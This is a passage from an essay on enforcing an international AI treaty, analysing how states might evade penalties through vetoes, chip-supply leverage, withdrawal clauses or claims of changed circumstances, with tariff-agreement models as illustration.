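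They illustrated the problem with a model of two countries that agree to lower their tariffs. Each can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so they require longer punishments, and in their example even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

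The numbers for tariffs do not carry over to AI, but the reasoning does. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage would gain far more by cheating than one that wants to protect its farmers. The other members might have no penalty large enough to stop it. Better drafting can make a penalty more certain, but it cannot make it larger than the members are able and willing to impose.

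A violator may also be able to veto its own punishment. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that rules for AI include safeguards to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. None of the three illustrations lets State G block penalties against itself. But if the treaty relied on the Security Council to impose penalties, a permanent member could veto those against itself. Under the binding vote, any three states friendly to State G can also block a finding.

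State H could undermine the penalties by refusing to apply them, even after losing the vote. The treaty can make that refusal a violation and extend the penalties to State H, but if State H supplies most of the world's memory chips, cutting it off might hurt the other members more than State H. The other members would have some leverage, because no country controls the whole supply chain and a chip factory needs foreign machines and materials. That leverage may shrink, since Scher and colleagues report that China is developing its own supply chain.

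Finally, State G could leave. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. This clause brings back individual judgment, even though the draft names a body to find violations, because the departing state decides for itself whether its reason is good enough. Many arms control treaties contain similar wording. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recounts that North Korea cited "extraordinary events" when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The legal status of that withdrawal is still in dispute, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons regardless.

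The treaty could at least provide that withdrawal does not take effect during an investigation, and that penalties for earlier violations continue after a state withdraws. State G would then find it harder to present its departure as lawful, and the other states would have a clear legal basis for keeping up the penalties.

State G might also argue, as the former neutrals did in 1936, that circumstances had changed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties now allows this only in narrow cases. The passage Finke quotes requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that it removed an essential basis of their consent, and that it radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that one likely example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. If the drafters name that event in the treaty and agree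 on a response, such as an emergency meeting or a temporary change to the training limit, State G can no longer claim that nobody foresaw it.
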